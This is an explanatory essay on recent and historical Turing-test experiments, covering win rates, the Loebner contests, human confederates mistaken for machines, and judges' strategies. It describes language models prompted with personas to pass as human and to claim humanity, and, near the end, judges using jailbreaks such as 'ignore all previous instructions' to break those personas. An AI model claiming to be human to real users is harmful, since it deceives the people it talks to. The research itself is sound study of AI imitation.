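Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges are not significantly better than chance at picking out the human. They acknowledge that almost any machine would pass if the experiment had too few games, because it would fail to detect a real difference. To guard against this, they required judges to do better than chance at telling ELIZA from a human, and the judges did.

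That shows the experiment could expose a crude machine, but not that it could expose a good but imperfect one. LLaMa's 45% with the students came from 108 games and has an interval from 36% to 55%. The true rate could be 50%, or it could be 40%, which would mean judges pick out the human in three games out of five. By the same criterion, even GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt passes with the Prolific group, where it won 32 of 76 games (42%). A stricter approach would be to decide in advance how close to 50% is close enough, then play enough games to show that the win rate is within that range. GPT-4.5's result with the persona doesn't have this problem, since its whole interval is above 50%.

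The results also show that machines have met Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, at least in games like these. Judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 64% of the time with the basic prompt. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *large language models pass the turing test*, one participant concluded that the prediction had come true a quarter of a century late. Another objected that ELIZA would have met the same definition in 1966, but it probably wouldn't have, because even in 2025 judges identified the human correctly in 77% of ELIZA's games.

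### Fifteen-minute games with GPT-5

The main addition to the published version is a third preregistered experiment, in which every game lasted a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5 and kept the same persona. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

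GPT-5 won 59% of its games (95% interval 51–67%), LLaMa 56% (48–63%) and ELIZA 17% (11–26%). Judges did no better than chance against either language model. The evidence that GPT-5 outscored people is much weaker than it is for GPT-4.5, because GPT-5's lead over 50% is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

GPT-5's score was well below GPT-4.5's, but we can't tell whether the extra time or the change of model was responsible. LLaMa is a better comparison because it played with the same persona both times. With Prolific judges, it won 65% of its five-minute games and 56% of its fifteen-minute ones. A drop of this size would occur by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence that extra time helped the judges.

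### Newer tests in Finnish, in speech and among friends

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finland in May 2026 and expected the machine to fail. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, had learnt from far less Finnish text than English. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs considerably from the formal Finnish of much published text. Finns use AI a lot, which might have helped them recognise its style. In an earlier experiment with human impostors, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

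Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each acting as both a judge and a human witness. There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. After each question, judges saw both answers, then said which witness they thought was human and how confident they were. They had to do this at least three times before making a final choice. The researchers recorded a choice as undecided if the judge reported the lowest confidence level.

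Of the 36 final choices, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and 3 were undecided (8%). Judges had done no better in their earlier choices, with 66 correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. ChatGPT 5.2 therefore passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion. Many judges had taken colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and the model wrote it well.

The result is surprising, but it comes from only 36 games. Excluding the three undecided games, judges were right in 17 out of 33, and the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 35% to 67%. This is consistent with a machine that nobody can detect and with one that Finns detect two times out of three. The experiment does count against the idea that language models can pass only in English, since a machine hopeless at Finnish would have lost nearly every game.

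Success in one community may not carry over to another. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing on fear and the discipline of training.

Machines do worse when they have to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that take in and produce speech. People correctly classified about 73% of all the dialogues, and 84% of those between a human and a machine. A voice gives judges more clues than text does, such as accent, rhythm and hesitation. Turing excluded such clues on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of whether machines pass his test, but it does limit what we can infer from success in text.

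Wellyanto and colleagues had a language model imitate one of the researchers to people who knew that researcher. They also set the model against human impostors. In these games, the model and a friend of the researcher both played the researcher, and the judge had to pick the real one, although neither was. Judges chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. The comparison with a human impostor is close in spirit to Turing's own standard, but ten rounds can't establish much, because guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

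### Short games and untrained judges

When the preprint appeared, Marcus replied that the bar was "artificially low", and he credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out problems in the details. Marcus argued that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours.

He is right that no one had shown this. The fifteen-minute games and the Finnish test partly answer his objection, because the machines still passed when judges had more time. But fifteen minutes is still far short of hours, and the longer Finnish games had few players and untrained judges. Jones and Bergen themselves propose tests that last an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as judges.

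Among ordinary judges, those who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were not consistently better at identifying the human. This is some evidence that a little familiarity isn't enough to beat the machine. But it doesn't show how well people would do if they had practised the game and learnt from their mistakes, because Jones and Bergen never told judges during the experiment whether they had been right.

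One participant in the study *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* tried the researchers' website and asked both witnesses how many words there were in the sentence "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One witness said eight and repeated the mistake when challenged, while the other correctly said nine and seemed puzzled by the challenge. The judge easily identified the human. A longer game wouldn't have helped a judge who didn't think to ask this question. A single game against an unknown model can't show how often the trick would work, but it does show how a judge who knows a particular weakness can exploit it.

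Marcus also pointed out that without the persona, "ChatGPT" lost to ELIZA. This is true of GPT-4o, which scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, but that gap is too small to mean anything in samples of this size. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt scored 36%, which was not significantly ahead of ELIZA in either group of participants but is if we combine the two. Still, Marcus has a point, because if the test mainly measured intelligence, a machine that can write essays and computer programs should have easily beaten a sixty-year-old chatbot.

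### The human opponents

Some of the machines' wins may be due more to dull or distracted human witnesses than to good imitation. Jones and Bergen gave students course credit and paid the Prolific participants, but they offered no bonus for winning, and they suggest that future experiments try incentives. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran their game with only human players, they offered bonuses of $5 each to the judge and the honest witness for a correct verdict, and $10 to the impostor for a wrong one.

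It is hard to say how many of GPT-4.5's wins came against unmotivated people. If silent or distracted witnesses had caused most of the machines' wins, judges should have done worse in games where one conversation had few messages. In the fifteen-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen found no link between judges' accuracy and either the average or the minimum number of messages in a game. But that experiment used GPT-5 rather than GPT-4.5, and a person can send many messages and still be dull. The researchers published the transcripts of all their games, so anyone can recount the results without the least responsive people.

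Reply speed is a related worry. A language model can write a reply almost instantly, so in their 2023 study Jones and Bergen delayed each message by about a second plus 0.3 seconds per character. A 50-character reply therefore took about 16 seconds. Judges cited slow replies as a sign of a human about equally often for people and for machines, which suggests that the delay was realistic. In the three-party games, the delay also depended on the length of the message the machine was answering. Even so, a machine that replies at a steady pace will say more in five minutes than a person who types slowly or stops to think.

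Segersven and Henttonen avoided this problem by showing judges both answers at the same time, so judges couldn't use speed as a clue and the machine couldn't say more by answering faster. But participants had to answer someone else's questions while judging, which may have made them worse at both. The researchers also told the machine how long the human's answer was and asked it to roughly match that length. This kept answer length from giving the machine away, but it gave the machine information about its opponent that an impostor would not normally have.

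### Who gets the credit for the persona?

Besides Marcus's complaint that the persona is a trick, one could argue that part of GPT-4.5's success belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions of some kind. A person wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as revealing that it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would remove the need for a persona prompt without changing anything important.

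Turing asked whether a machine could play the game well, and he expected people to program it, which is a good reason to accept that a prompted machine can pass. But a prompted pass is weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided. The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 exactly what its goal was, and the model still failed to work out that it should stop sounding like an assistant. Jones and Bergen concede that this matters. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

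The Finnish test weakens this objection for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible impostor. It suggested playing an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, casual and sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details, occasionally dodges a question, and claims to be human if asked. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers used this prompt in every game, adding only the instruction about length.

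A model wrote a persona good enough to pass the test, and the character was much the same as the one Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. People still had to ask the model for a prompt and feed it back, and the model may have learnt from prompts in Jones and Bergen's earlier studies. But writing the persona no longer seems to require a human with special insight into how people sound. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4.5 could also have written a persona that passes.

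The test was also unfair to the human witnesses, who had no persona. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. A coached machine beat uncoached people, but until someone tries this, we don't know whether it would beat coached ones.

### What a 73% win rate shows

Under these conditions and with these participants, judges were more likely to pick GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human than to pick its human opponent. That is more than a pass, though a machine that judges prefer this strongly has, in one sense, failed to be indistinguishable from people. Jones called the higher-than-human score "hard to interpret", according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

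People won the other 27% of these games. The judge in a three-party test has to reject one witness even if both seem human, so this result doesn't mean that judges generally took people for machines. A person's chance of winning depends on the opponent, and people from the same two groups won 77% of their games against ELIZA.

The figure also combines games against many people, so we can't tell from it how many of them GPT-4.5 would usually beat. Jones and Bergen write that to succeed, a machine "must appear more human than half of the real people it is compared to". That is true if we count games, but not necessarily if we count people. Suppose that 46 people out of 100 always lost to the machine and the other 54 won exactly half their games. The machine's win rate would be 0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 50% = 73%, yet most of the people would be its equals. Or suppose that 81 people lost nine games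 out of ten to the machine and the other 19 beat it every time. Its win rate would again be about 73%.

The experiment doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. Its 284 participants played 254 games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, so on average each person faced it less than once. To find out whether some people reliably beat the machine, researchers would have to have the same people play it many times.

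## How often are real people judged to be machines?

Judges mistake real people for machines in roughly one verdict out of ten in some tests and one out of three in others. Some people are also much more convincing than others. Although the contests of the 1990s were small, they show this difference better than the recent experiments, because every judge on a panel questioned the same few people.

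### The Shakespeare expert

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for programs that hold conversations. Its founder, the New York businessman Hugh Loebner, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and the best entry each year won a smaller prize. The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes how it worked in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

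The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. They found the human witnesses, whom the contest called confederates, in the same way. Six programs took part. The organisers had planned for four confederates, but the rented computers failed and only two could participate. The resulting delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

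No program at the time could handle open conversation, so each witness, human or machine, had a single topic. Judges had to keep to it and avoid "trickery or guile". Each judge then ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for programs and those they took for people. The average rank decided the prize.

On average, judges ranked both human confederates above all six programs. But some judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a program, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than any human would. Shieber and Discover (1992) both put the number at three out of ten. The contest's director, the psychologist Robert Epstein, counted two judges who mistook a confederate for a computer. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) also gives two, and Seibel (1992),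 who interviewed Clay, gives the same number in *Turing Test, Etc*. So 70% or 80% of the judges took Clay for human. Shieber mentions no such mistake about the other confederate, Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing.

These judges were not especially suspicious. According to Seibel, the organisers had applicants chat with ELIZA at the interviews, on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said it was a human. In the contest, the judges called programs human in 8 of 60 verdicts. Five of those went to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation".

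Some of the mistakes about people may have come from the scoring form. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, but Epstein later said that two judges drew the line after just one entry. If he meant that they called only one witness human, each must have called at least one of the two real people a program, which would account for all the mistakes he counted. A judge who thought Clay slightly less human than Gozo, and who wrongly allowed for only one person, would have called Clay a program without finding Clay machine-like.

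### Five people and eight judges

The third contest had five confederates and three programs. The eight judges all came from the news media, and each talked to every witness twice, for ten minutes and then for eight. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), whose editor was one of the judges, lists the mistakes they made about each person. A zero below means that it lists no mistakes about that person.

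| Confederate's topic | Judges who said "program" | Judged-human rate | Place in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom cars | 0 of 8 | 100% | Most human |
| Cooking | 0 of 8 | 100% | Second |
| Baseball | 0 of 8 | 100% | Third |
| Martial arts | 2 of 8 | 75% | Not given |
| Abortion | 5 of 8 | 38% | Not given |

Judges got 7 of their 40 verdicts on people wrong, or 18%, but five of the seven mistakes were about one person. If all five confederates had been equally convincing, and each mistake equally likely to fall on any of them, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in forty. So some people do seem less human than others, at least when they talk about the topics these five had.

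The transcripts suggest why. The confederate on abortion gave short answers, claimed to be pro-life and then pro-choice, and admitted deceiving the judge out of love for a good argument. A program that had lost track of the conversation might contradict itself similarly. The car enthusiast described years of showing a 1970 Volkswagen in California and explained what was wrong with lowriders. People also tell personal stories more readily about cars than about abortion, so we can't separate the effect of the person from that of the topic.

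A perfect record over eight judges does not mean that judges would always recognise someone as human, because the 95% interval for eight out of eight runs from 68% to 100%. Telling a person whom judges recognise 95% of the time from one they recognise 80% of the time would take many more verdicts than any of these contests provided.

Results varied in a similar way at later contests. In 2000, judges at Dartmouth College spent about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four people. Three of the four people were mistaken for a computer by at least one judge, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). At another Loebner contest, covered by LA Weekly, judges ranked two people and eight programs. One person came first and the other came eighth, below six of the programs.

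### The Most Human Human

Because judges ranked everyone, the organisers could also identify the most convincing person, whom they named the Most Human Human. The programmers were competing for a separate award, the Most Human Computer.

Charles Platt, a journalist and science fiction writer, was the Most Human Human of 1994. Christian (2011), in *Mind vs. Machine*, quotes Platt's explanation that he won by "being moody, irritable, and obnoxious". This is a reasonable way to stand out from programs that are bland or eager to please, but it might not have helped him much against MGonz, a program that resorted to insults whenever it had no other reply. Mark Humphrys, a student in Dublin, put MGonz online in 1989, and a stranger in Iowa argued with it for almost an hour and a half. As Christian points out, a retort only has to answer the previous remark, so a program can keep up a quarrel without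 keeping track of how it began.

Brian Christian, a writer on science and philosophy, won the title in Brighton in 2009. Each of the four judges chatted for five minutes with one witness, then five with another, and took ten more to decide which was human. The organisers told Christian that he was human and should just be himself. He thought this was bad advice and spent months preparing.

Christian read the transcripts of earlier contests and found many of the confederates dull. In 2008, one judge felt sorry for the hidden humans because they must be bored of talking about the weather. When another judge asked whether there were too many cars on the road, the confederate replied, "it's not for me to say". The program in the same pairing joked about religion from its first line. Christian concluded that the worst thing a confederate could do was to wait for questions and answer them briefly,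 because that used up the time and gave the judge little evidence.

The contest software also showed each letter as the other person typed it. Programs usually took turns, so Christian deliberately didn't. He typed almost constantly, added to his own answers when the judge paused, and interrupted when he could see where a question was going. With one judge, he made 1,089 keystrokes in five minutes, compared with 356 by a program called Cleverbot. The typing switched between him and the judge 492 times, compared with 33 times for Cleverbot. He also relied on personal details and his writing style, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, and no judge took him for a computer.

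Christian's keystroke counts show that a person can deliberately behave in ways the programs of the day couldn't match, but the contest is weak evidence that his training raised his score. None of the other three confederates lost a vote to a program either, including an engineer whose answers Christian thought stiff and evasive, so evidently nobody needed preparation to beat those programs. It may have moved Christian up the ranking, but a ranking of four people by four judges could easily have come out differently on another day. A reviewer of Christian's book in American Scientist (2011) accuses him of reading too much into the event, which seems fair on this point.

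In 2008, judges preferred a program to a person five times. In three of those cases the program was Elbot, which faced twelve judges. Elbot didn't enter in 2009, so the people may have done better than in 2008 simply because their strongest opponent was gone. Christian's main tactic wouldn't work in most tests today anyway, since participants usually send whole messages and can't interrupt each other mid-sentence.

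### The confederate effect

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised several British contests, call it the confederate effect when a judge mistakes a hidden human for a machine. The term goes back at least to *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry's pilot study of transcripts from the 2003 Loebner contest. Two judges in that contest rated the hidden man "definitely a machine", and two gave the hidden woman the same rating. Shah and Henry showed some of the conversations to 99 children and adults. These readers identified the winning program in one of its conversations, but they also mistook some of the humans for machines, even though they were only reading and had no five-minute limit.

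Warwick and Shah later published transcripts from a day of tests at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, in *Human misidentification in Turing tests*. Thirty judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs took part in the 180 tests. Warwick and Shah examine conversations in which judges mistook people for machines, and try to work out what misled them. Their article for OpenMind includes cases where the judge classed a person as definitely a machine. These examples show that judges can be confidently wrong about people, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked the conversations for the mistakes in them.

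Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, complain that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students drew false conclusions about the 2008 Loebner finals from too little evidence. Floridi's group had judged nine of the 96 tests. Nine conversations are too few to estimate how often judges misidentify people, and the same caution applies to a handful of published transcripts.

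### Eugene Goostman's excuses

The chatbot Eugene Goostman had its famous success in 2014 at another of Warwick and Shah's events, held at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges took part, and each test was a five-minute comparison of a human and a machine. Goostman fooled 33% of the judges, which would be ten of the thirty, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 51%.

People may have lost fewer than a third of those games. Warwick and Shah describe the successful deceptions as conversations that left the judge unsure which witness was the machine. If they counted undecided judges as fooled, some of the ten may never have taken the human for a machine. In a forced choice, half of the undecided judges would have guessed right.

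Goostman's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, lowered judges' expectations. They could attribute his odd English to its being his second language, and his gaps in knowledge and sudden changes of subject to his age. The same mistakes might have exposed a program claiming to be an English adult.

Programmers had used this trick for decades. Shieber calls it "PARRY's finesse", after a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built to imitate a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, Colby's group gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and asked them to pick out the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Real paranoid patients often ignore a question or answer a different one, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. The experiment also shows how badly human witnesses can do, since psychiatrists who are guessing will mistake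 a real patient for the program about half the time.

Weintraub's "whimsical conversation" worked the same way in 1991, because any nonsense the program produced could pass for whimsy. Another program in that contest played a seven-year-old and fooled one judge.

A real person with a good excuse for their mistakes can still be taken for a machine. In the third Loebner contest, the martial arts enthusiast asked what "succinct" meant and wrote like someone still learning English, and two of the eight judges took this person for a program. Perhaps Goostman's age and nationality helped because the program stated them, while judges had to guess why this person's English was poor. One transcript isn't enough to tell, but an organiser could easily test this by having some confederates mention where they come from.

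### A hotel full of people and language models

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can be told apart from language models, using TuringHotel, an online group chat for 17 people and 19 language-model participants. The machine participants ran on four fairly small, freely downloadable models. The software put participants into rooms of four under the names A, B, C and D, and they talked for three minutes about anything they liked. Everyone, human or machine, then had to say which of the others were human. Nobody knew beforehand how many humans were in the room.

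The human judges mistook about 34% of the real people they met for machines. Only half of the participants they judged to be human were people.

This reading follows the paper's main text, which treats "human" as the category the judges were trying to detect, although one caption treats "AI" that way. The other figures support the main text. If half of the judges' picks were wrong, they made as many false picks as correct ones, so the size of the category (correct picks plus misses) equals the total number of errors (false picks plus misses). Di Maio and colleagues report an accuracy of 72%, so at most 28% of the verdicts were errors, and the category made up at most 28% of the participants being judged. Machines wrote 60% to 95% of the messages in most rooms, so this minority was almost certainly the people.

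Judges mistook 34% of the people for machines, a high error rate given that the machines' prompts didn't mention the test or tell them to pass for human. One prompt described a lazy assistant, and another a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and provides references. Judges also had clues in the writing itself. The machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

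People may have been mistaken for machines partly because they wrote so little. Their messages averaged 5.3 words, and each machine sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person. Two or three short remarks in a three-minute group chat give the others little to judge. The procedure also made people more likely to be classed as machines, because judges had to name the humans, and anyone they forgot to name counted as a machine. Di Maio and colleagues suspect that mistakes in filling in the form caused some of the errors.

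With 17 participants, 13 of them from computing, the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The measured rate is close to the 33% or 34% in Jones and Bergen's first two-party experiments. The formats are so different that this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the old contests, where the figure was nearer 10% or 20%, are not a good guide to how often people are judged to be machines now.

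### What the human witness is told, and has to gain

Organisers think a lot about the machines and very little about what the people should do. In a 1997 Salon account, a confederate in the previous year's Loebner contest recalls the sponsor's advice as "Don't try to be a computer." Hill, in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, finds that even the extensive commentary on the test neglects these instructions. They could settle whether the human should answer personal questions or refuse, whether they should solve a puzzle or dismiss it as silly, and whether they may simply sulk.

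Turing said the human should help the judge, but a witness may not know what would help. Suppose the judge asks a riddle. A person who dismisses it as silly is behaving like a chatbot that changes the subject when it can't answer, while a full and correct answer may get a person mistaken for a machine, as Clay was. If an organiser told witnesses to attempt every question and explain how they got their answers, the same people would probably be judged human more often.

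Programmers at the Loebner contests also had more to gain than the hidden humans. The programmer of the best program usually won $3,000, while the best confederate got a certificate. The hidden humans in Warwick and Shah's tests apparently received no reward. Christian cared enough about the certificate to prepare for months, but most volunteers presumably didn't, and someone with nothing to gain may enjoy misleading the judge, as the confederate on abortion seems to have done. None of these organisers tested the same people with and without a reward, so we don't know how much difference money would make.

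Whether a machine matches "the human score" can depend solely on which people it is compared with. In the third Loebner contest, judges called the confederates human in 33 of 40 verdicts, or 83%. A program that convinced seven of the eight judges (88%) would have beaten that average. If the organisers had replaced the confederate on abortion with a second car enthusiast whom all eight judges recognised as human, the average would have been 38 of 40, or 95%, and the same program would have fallen short.

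## Why do judges get it wrong?

A judge who mistakes a person for a machine may be unable to tell the two apart, or may be inclined to suspect everyone. Raw error rates mix these causes, so psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on unclear evidence.

### Sensitivity and bias

The theory assumes that every conversation leaves the judge with an overall impression of how human the witness seems. Impressions of people form one bell curve, and impressions of machines form another. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is above some cut-off. A sensible cut-off produces few mistakes if the curves are far apart, but if they overlap a lot, moving it to mistake fewer machines for people means mistaking more people for machines, and vice versa.

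Let *H* be the share of people whom judges call human and *F* the share of machines whom they call human. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first number, d′, is the judges' **sensitivity**, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The second, c, is their **criterion**, the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. Judges lean towards "human" when c is negative and towards "machine" when it is positive.

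In the 2024 two-party experiment, Jones and Bergen found that judges called people human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54% and ELIZA 22%. For GPT-4, the calculation goes:

- *z*(67%) = 0.44 and *z*(54%) = 0.10
- d′ = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34
- c = −½ (0.44 + 0.10) = −0.27

For ELIZA, *z*(22%) = −0.77, so d′ is about 1.2 and c is about 0.17.

A d′ of 0.34 is low. Judges with that sensitivity and no lean at all would be right 57% of the time, hardly more often than these judges with their lean. Their mistakes therefore came almost entirely from the overlap between the curves. (With about 100 games of each kind, the 95% interval for d′ runs from roughly 0 to 0.7, though Jones and Bergen's own regression puts the gap between people and GPT-4 more firmly above zero.)

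The values of c for GPT-4 and ELIZA have opposite signs, although both calculations use the same cut-off, 0.44 standard deviations below the average person. c is measured from the midpoint between the human curve and the machine's. ELIZA's curve is much further from the human one than GPT-4's is, so its midpoint is further away too, and the cut-off falls on the other side of it. The difference in c doesn't mean that judges trusted GPT-4 and suspected ELIZA, because they didn't know which witness they had.

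Judges were not too suspicious of people, even though they called only 67% of them human. A judge with no lean who had to separate people from GPT-4 at the same sensitivity would have called only 57% of people human. Jones and Bergen expect people's score to fall as machines improve. Humans are easy to spot when the machines are poor. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, judges had a d′ above 2 and almost no lean, by the same calculation.

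Bias can still matter in a two-party test. In their earlier public experiment, Jones and Bergen reported that players tended to answer "machine", perhaps because they assumed that few humans were online or hated the thought of being deceived. Any players who assumed that few humans were online were right. Only 793 of the 4,730 games that the researchers analysed had a human witness, so for a player who knew nothing else, the odds were about five to one that the witness was a machine. A three-party test removes this problem.

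When a judge has to choose which of two witnesses is human, sensitivity is usually calculated as d′ = √2 × *z*(share of correct choices). Judges picked the human in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, which gives √2 × (−0.61) = −0.87. The result is negative because judges misread a real difference. Neither low sensitivity nor a bias toward one answer explains that, but wrong ideas about how people and machines write could.

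### Do the words give the machine away?

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, investigated whether judges fail because the text contains no clues to whether a person or a machine wrote it, or because they miss the clues. They used written answers to the Strange Stories test instead of live conversations. In this test, people read short scenes involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking or doing. The researchers kept only answers that counted as correct, so that nobody could identify the machine by its bad reasoning. They paired 119 answers by GPT-4, and later 120 by GPT-5, with human answers to the same stories.

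The judges were 3,824 people from Prolific, who each read one story and one pair of answers. Some had to pick the human's answer, and the rest had to pick the AI's. They then rated their confidence and explained their choice. The last column below is a rough conversion from d′.

| Machine | Judge looks for | d′ (95% interval) | Correct choices, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | the AI's answer | 1.36 (1.18–1.53) | three in four |
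| GPT-4 | the human's answer | 1.10 (0.93–1.28) | a little over 70% |
| GPT-5 | the AI's answer | 0.77 (0.54–0.99) | 65% |
| GPT-5 | the human's answer | 0.27 (0.07–0.48) | 55% |

Judges beat chance every time, but they did much worse against the newer model. They also did better when they looked for the AI than when they looked for the human, which is odd because there was one answer of each kind, so finding either one identifies the other. The three-party Turing test asks judges to find the human, which was the harder task here.

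The researchers then measured twelve features of each answer, such as its length, its typos and how much it repeated itself. A simple statistical model that used only these features could pick out the human answer in about 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92% or 93% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4 wrote longer and more repetitive answers than people did, with fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer, but they had denser punctuation and, again, fewer typos. So the text did contain the information, and people failed to use most of it. (GPT-5, acting as a judge of the same pairs, did far better than they did.)

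The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage, however. The researchers fitted the model to a set of pairs labelled with the right answers, while each person saw a single pair and no worked examples. You can't know that a machine punctuates more heavily than people until you have compared a fair amount of writing by both.

Zhao and colleagues worked out which features swayed the judges. With GPT-4, judges tended to assume the longer answer was the AI's, and they were usually right. With GPT-5, they still relied heavily on length, although it was no longer a useful clue, and made little use of punctuation or typos. The researchers suggest that judges had learnt a rule from older models and not updated it.

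They measured this with what they call alignment, the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, one showing how each feature really pointed and the other showing how judges treated it. Alignment is 1 if judges weigh every feature correctly, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if judges weigh every feature in the wrong direction. Suppose only length and typos matter, and matter equally, with length pointing to a machine and typos to a person. A judge who treats both as equally strong signs of a machine is looking at the right features but misreads typos, and gets an alignment of 0. Against GPT-4, the real judges scored 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. Against GPT-5, they scored 0.62 and 0.35.

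Against GPT-4, the features that judges mentioned in their explanations matched moderately well with the ones that swayed them, at 0.64 and 0.62 on the same scale. Against GPT-5, the judges who looked for the AI made more correct choices than those who looked for the human, but they named the features that had influenced them no better than chance would. Apparently people can pick up on a real difference and then explain it wrongly, which is a reason to be careful with the explanations that judges give in Turing tests.

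Familiarity with chatbots helped in only one of the four conditions. Among judges looking for GPT-5's answer, those who used chatbots at least a few times a week were more accurate, and they relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. This fits the idea that people update their rules by reading what current models write. But the effect may not be general, since frequent users had no clear advantage when they looked for the human answer or when the model was GPT-4.

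Earlier results on familiarity with language models are just as inconsistent. In the public test, Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew something about language models did better, mostly compared with people who knew nothing. They found no such effect in the 2024 experiment, although older judges were somewhat less accurate. That age difference didn't appear consistently in the three-party games.

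The percentages from the Strange Stories pairs don't carry over to a Turing test, because nobody had told the models to imitate a person in each answer and the judges couldn't ask questions. A persona prompt telling a model to misspell words would weaken the typo clue, or even reverse it.

### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in the five-minute three-party games, and a game could have several labels. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's job or what they had been doing that day. In 50%, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked directly whether the witness was human, in 13% they checked whether it was aware of things like the weather or the game's interface, and in only 12% they tested its knowledge or reasoning.

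Most of the natural ways to get to know a stranger are poor ways to expose a language model. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least accurate approaches. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keys, or tried to break the model's instructions with a jailbreak, which typically tells the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either approach.

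The table compares these results with the two earlier experiments, where judges faced one witness at a time. A dash means that Jones and Bergen didn't single out the approach.

| What the judge did | Public test, 2023 | Two-party test, 2024 | Three-party test, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak | – | – | Most accurate |
| Wrote in another language | Among the most accurate | – | – |
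| Accused the witness of being an AI | Often came before a correct verdict | 80% correct | – |
| Asked about logic or maths | – | 78% correct | – |
| Asked about human experiences | Among the most accurate | 75% correct | Among the least accurate |
| Asked about the weather | Among the least accurate | – | Among the least accurate |

Judges in the 2024 experiment were right in about 60% of all games, so the approaches with percentages did well by comparison, but they may not have caused the better results. A judge usually accuses a witness of being an AI when already suspicious, so the accusation may add nothing. Jones and Bergen raise a similar doubt about nonsense and jailbreaks, which may have worked because they took the model outside its usual kind of conversation, or because the people who thought of them were better judges anyway.

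Jailbreaks in particular may work because the persona exists only in the model's instructions. If a judge gets the model to abandon them, it may go back to responding like a helpful assistant. A person who receives the same message will probably be puzzled or make a joke. But a developer who expects a jailbreak can tell the model how to respond, so the trick may not keep working in these games.

Questions about human experiences went from one of the best approaches to one of the worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they learn from so much writing about such experiences. But this was also true of GPT-4, and the same questions seemed to work against it. Newer models may be better at using what they learnt. The earlier figure may also have been partly luck, since it comes only from those of some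 400 games that included such a question.

The students asked more about logic and maths, while the Prolific participants asked more about emotions and more often tried to get witnesses to say something taboo. But when Jones and Bergen compared games in which both groups used the same approach, the students were more accurate with all but one approach, so better questions don't explain their advantage either. They may have been better at interpreting the answers, or they may have had more in common with their human witnesses.

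### The reasons judges give

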